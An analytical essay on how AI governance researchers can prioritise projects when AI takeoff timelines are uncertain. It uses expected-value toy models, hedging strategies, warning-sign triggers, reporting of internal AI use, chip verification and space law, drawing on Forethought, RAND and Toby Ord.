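Writers who expect uncontrollable AI mostly ask how to stop it. If a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone no matter who built it, there is little point in working out who should command it. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* quotes Yudkowsky's 2008 premise that self-improving AI would reach superintelligence in "weeks or less". Anyone who believed that had to look for ways to stop AI in advance, because a few weeks is too short to negotiate a treaty.

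If AI will do what its operators want, the main question is who the operators are, so Forethought studies coups and how to share the gains from AI. Expecting a race raises questions about who is ahead, theft and sabotage. Aschenbrenner asks how the US could stay ahead, while Hendrycks and colleagues ask how rivals could deter each other from trying to pull ahead.

MIRI's agenda depends less on assumptions about takeoff speed than on assumptions about how difficult alignment is, whereas Aschenbrenner's case for merging the AI companies depends heavily on takeoff speed.

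The choice of whom to study can also hide assumptions about timelines. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares worlds in which AI fully automates AI research by 2027, 2035 or 2045. In the 2027 world, one of today's leading American companies very likely does so first. By 2035, other companies or a government project may have overtaken today's leaders, and by 2045 China is about as likely to lead as the US. A study of how an American company's board could restrain its chief executive therefore implicitly relies on short timelines.

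### A break-even calculation

Suppose a researcher must choose between two projects. The specialised one, an emergency plan for a takeoff lasting months, is worth 10 if takeoff is fast and 1 if it is slow. The general one, training AI experts for government, is worth 6 either way. If p is the chance of a fast takeoff, the specialised project has an expected value of 10p + (1 − p), or 1 + 9p. This is higher than the general project's 6 only if p is above 5/9, or about 56%.

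At even odds she should choose the general project, which scores 6 against 5.5 for the specialised one. The gap is narrow enough that small changes to the payoffs can matter more than a better forecast. The table shows two such changes. In the first, other researchers have already done the easiest work on one question, which halves the value of adding another person. In the second, a project takes so long that a fast takeoff has a 50% chance of arriving before it is finished and making it worthless.

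| Change to the example | Specialised project (fast / slow) | General project (fast / slow) | Specialised project wins if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 / 1 | 6 / 6 | 56% |
| The general question is crowded | 10 / 1 | 3 / 3 | 22% |
| The specialised question is crowded | 5 / 0.5 | 6 / 6 | Never |
| The general project may be late | 10 / 1 | 3 / 6 | 42% |
| The specialised project may be late | 5 / 1 | 6 / 6 | Never |
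| Both may be late | 5 / 1 | 3 / 6 | 71% |

Slow work can be worth doing even under a deadline. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Ord considers writing a book, which needs about five years to have much effect. In March 2026 he put the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so the book kept 80% of its expected value. Someone convinced by the AI Futures Project's newer forecasts might put that chance at 70%. Even then, a book that would otherwise do ten times as much good as the alternative would do three times as much.

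The benefits also depend on how much a person can change in each world. In a rough note on timelines, Forethought estimates that if AI doesn't take over, the future is worth 30–50% more in the 2035 case than in the 2027 case, largely because power is less likely to end up in a few hands. Cutting the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case would then do as much good as cutting it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case. Forethought concludes that experienced researchers who can start now should probably focus on short timelines, where they may be able to reduce the risk by enough to outweigh this difference. It thinks funders may do better focusing on 2035, because new organisations need time before they can use a lot of money well. Work on problems other than takeover probably does the most good if AGI is more than ten years away.

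These estimates involve a lot of guesswork. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor reject this kind of calculation for AI policy because even the direction of some effects is uncertain. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) recommends an alternative called robust decision-making. Planners test a strategy against hundreds of plausible futures, rather than forecasting one, to find where it fails.

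In the example, a researcher who refused to use probabilities could compare the two possible mistakes. The specialised project scores 5 points below the better choice if takeoff is slow, and the general project scores 4 points below it if takeoff is fast. That slightly favours the general project. She no longer has to guess how likely each takeoff speed is, but she still has to guess how much each outcome is worth.

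Better evidence about which world is coming would help more. If p is 50% and she could find out before choosing, she would expect to score 8 instead of 6. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* says writers from both camps are developing measures to tell their futures apart. These measures have to work early, because a researcher who learns that takeoff is fast only after it has begun can't go back and choose the other project.

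### Ways to hedge

The most obvious method is to choose work that helps in every scenario. The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) recommends building government expertise, ways to evaluate AI and forums for international coordination, which would remain useful if a new kind of AI replaced today's models. Barnett and Scher strongly favour one of their four scenarios, but even they list some questions that matter in all four, such as how many AI chips exist and how the cost of running models is changing.

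This method doesn't work for measures that help in one future and harm in another. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that compromise won't solve the problem either. A government that restricted half of all open models might concentrate the market while still letting dangerous capabilities spread.

Governments can prepare a response now and agree to use it only if specific warning signs appear. Sarma and colleagues suggest two signs that should make people reconsider long timelines: AI completing software projects that take several weeks without help, and AI doing more than half of AI research. The second is close to the trigger that MacAskill and Moorhouse propose.

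Whether the second sign has appeared depends on how "half of AI research" is defined. Some companies might already have passed that mark if it means half of the code, but they might be years away if it means half of the decisions about which experiments to run. Sarma and colleagues also warn against expecting policy to respond automatically. AI has already passed professional exams and beaten benchmarks that were meant to last for years, and no single milestone changed policy dramatically.

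Mengesha proposes making organisations commit in advance. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans in a public authority's registry, stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would use. The authority could then notice, for example, that a power company expected help from an agency that had no plan to provide it. Organisations could also put up money that they would lose if they failed to act. But Mengesha expects companies to resist, because vague plans leave them more freedom. False alarms would also make people less willing to respond next time.

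Different signs should trigger different policies. Sarma and colleagues want security measures to respond to what AI can do in tests, because a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous before anyone sells it. Help for workers can wait for actual job losses, but governments need to create the programmes beforehand, because unemployment insurance would arrive years late if they started designing it after mass layoffs.

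An Off Switch is one example of keeping options open. More generally, researchers can look for decisions that would be hard to undo and ask whether those decisions can wait. Some options are expensive to keep open, though. A law that lets inspectors into AI companies is useful only if the government keeps employing inspectors who understand what they see.

**Spreading the work.** Not every researcher has to hedge. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), Ord recommends that people specialise while the field as a whole covers every plausible timeline. Suppose two researchers face the original choice at even odds, and a second person on either project adds half as much as the first:

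| How they divide the work | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Both choose the specialised project | 8.25 |
| Both choose the general project | 9 |
| One chooses each | 11.5 |

If each of them considered only her own project, both would choose the general one, and together they would achieve less. Someone therefore needs to know what everyone is doing, and funders are in the best position to find out. Ord thinks governments hedge too little against AI coming soon, while the people already working on AI risk may be betting on it. He says he can't be sure, because nobody has a full picture of their work.

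### Transparency, verification and space law

Requiring companies to report how they use AI internally is the easiest of these three to justify. The reports would give governments some warning if takeoff is fast, and evidence against drastic measures if it is slow. Sarma and colleagues consider the automation of AI research the most relevant early sign of rapid gains, and say companies can measure it much more reliably than outsiders could. They suggest an industry agreement, or one organised by government, because no company wants to be the first to publish such figures.

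Researchers still have to decide what companies should report, and how often. In the third year of the toy model's r = 2 case, software doubles four times, so an annual report could arrive after most of the change it was meant to show. A small set of monthly figures, such as the share of experiments that AI chooses and runs, might be more useful than a long annual report. METR's experience at Anthropic suggests that the most informative evidence is also what companies most want to hide, so the rules would need to specify who may see the full version.

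Verification technology has a much harder deadline, because secure monitoring devices for chips may not be ready if takeoff begins in 2027. A portfolio should therefore include cruder methods that inspectors could use immediately. Ord gives an example from the Cold War, when the US and the Soviet Union reduced their nuclear bombers by sawing the planes in half and leaving the pieces where the other side's spy planes could see them. He suggests that the US and China could similarly destroy matching numbers of AI chips. According to Wiblin, Ord thinks many people who call verification impossible have spent less than a day thinking about it.

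If takeoff is slow, verification research would still help governments track smuggled chips or check compliance with a more modest agreement. But installing the monitoring devices could give governments more power over ordinary computing without preventing any catastrophe, so research on the devices is a better hedge than a law that requires everyone to use them.

Space law looks like the weakest of the three, since large-scale mining may be decades away if progress is slow. But early rules may last, so the deadline depends on when diplomats write them as well as on AI. The triggered rules that MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest would suit a fast or a slow takeoff. They also point out that fairly few experts work on space governance, so a handful of researchers might persuade most of the people who matter. That justifies having a few specialists ready to advise on draft rules, but not a large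 programme on property rights in other galaxies.

### The case against hedging

Research that helps in every scenario may help too little in the scenarios that matter most. A researcher's choice of project could affect whether humanity survives a fast takeoff, but it may make little difference in a slow one if people have decades to correct their mistakes.

This can change the earlier calculation. If whatever a project achieves in a fast takeoff matters five times as much, the specialised project is worth 50 in a fast takeoff and 1 otherwise, while the general one is worth 30 and 6. The specialised project then has the higher expected value whenever the chance of a fast takeoff is above 20%, down from 56%.

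The general project's 30 may also be too high. Measures that every camp accepts tend to be the least demanding, and a company could publish excellent reports about an intelligence explosion without slowing it down. Sarma and colleagues concede that on the shortest timelines, most of the research they recommend won't matter.

Specialised work may also keep more of its value in a slow takeoff than it seems. Sarma and colleagues say that plans for difficult scenarios often help in easier ones. If the emergency plan in the original example were worth 3 in a slow takeoff instead of 1, it would be the better choice whenever the probability of a rapid takeoff was above 43%. The people who wrote the plan could also move on to other problems.

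One reply is that high stakes are no reason to work on a scenario if the work can't affect the outcome. If AI automates its own research in 2027, most new projects will barely have started. Forethought notes that the effective altruism community, a movement that tries to do good using evidence, has grown by 10–25% a year. At that rate, it would have about two to six times its present resources by 2035. Some of the most valuable preparation for 2035, such as training students or building an AI safety field in China, has to start well before then.

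Sarma and colleagues point out that people can defend any precaution by citing a possible catastrophe, while the downsides of precaution are easy to overlook because nobody can count the inventions it prevented. Some precautions also create new dangers, such as the concentrated markets that worry Narayanan and Kapoor.

This reply is stronger against drastic policies than against research on them. If takeoff turns out to be slow, a few people will have lost some years of work studying how to halt AI development, whereas an actual halt could delay medical and economic progress for everyone. A researcher who gives a fast takeoff a 25% chance could reasonably spend her career preparing for one while opposing a halt today. She would still have to consider whether her work might encourage a race.
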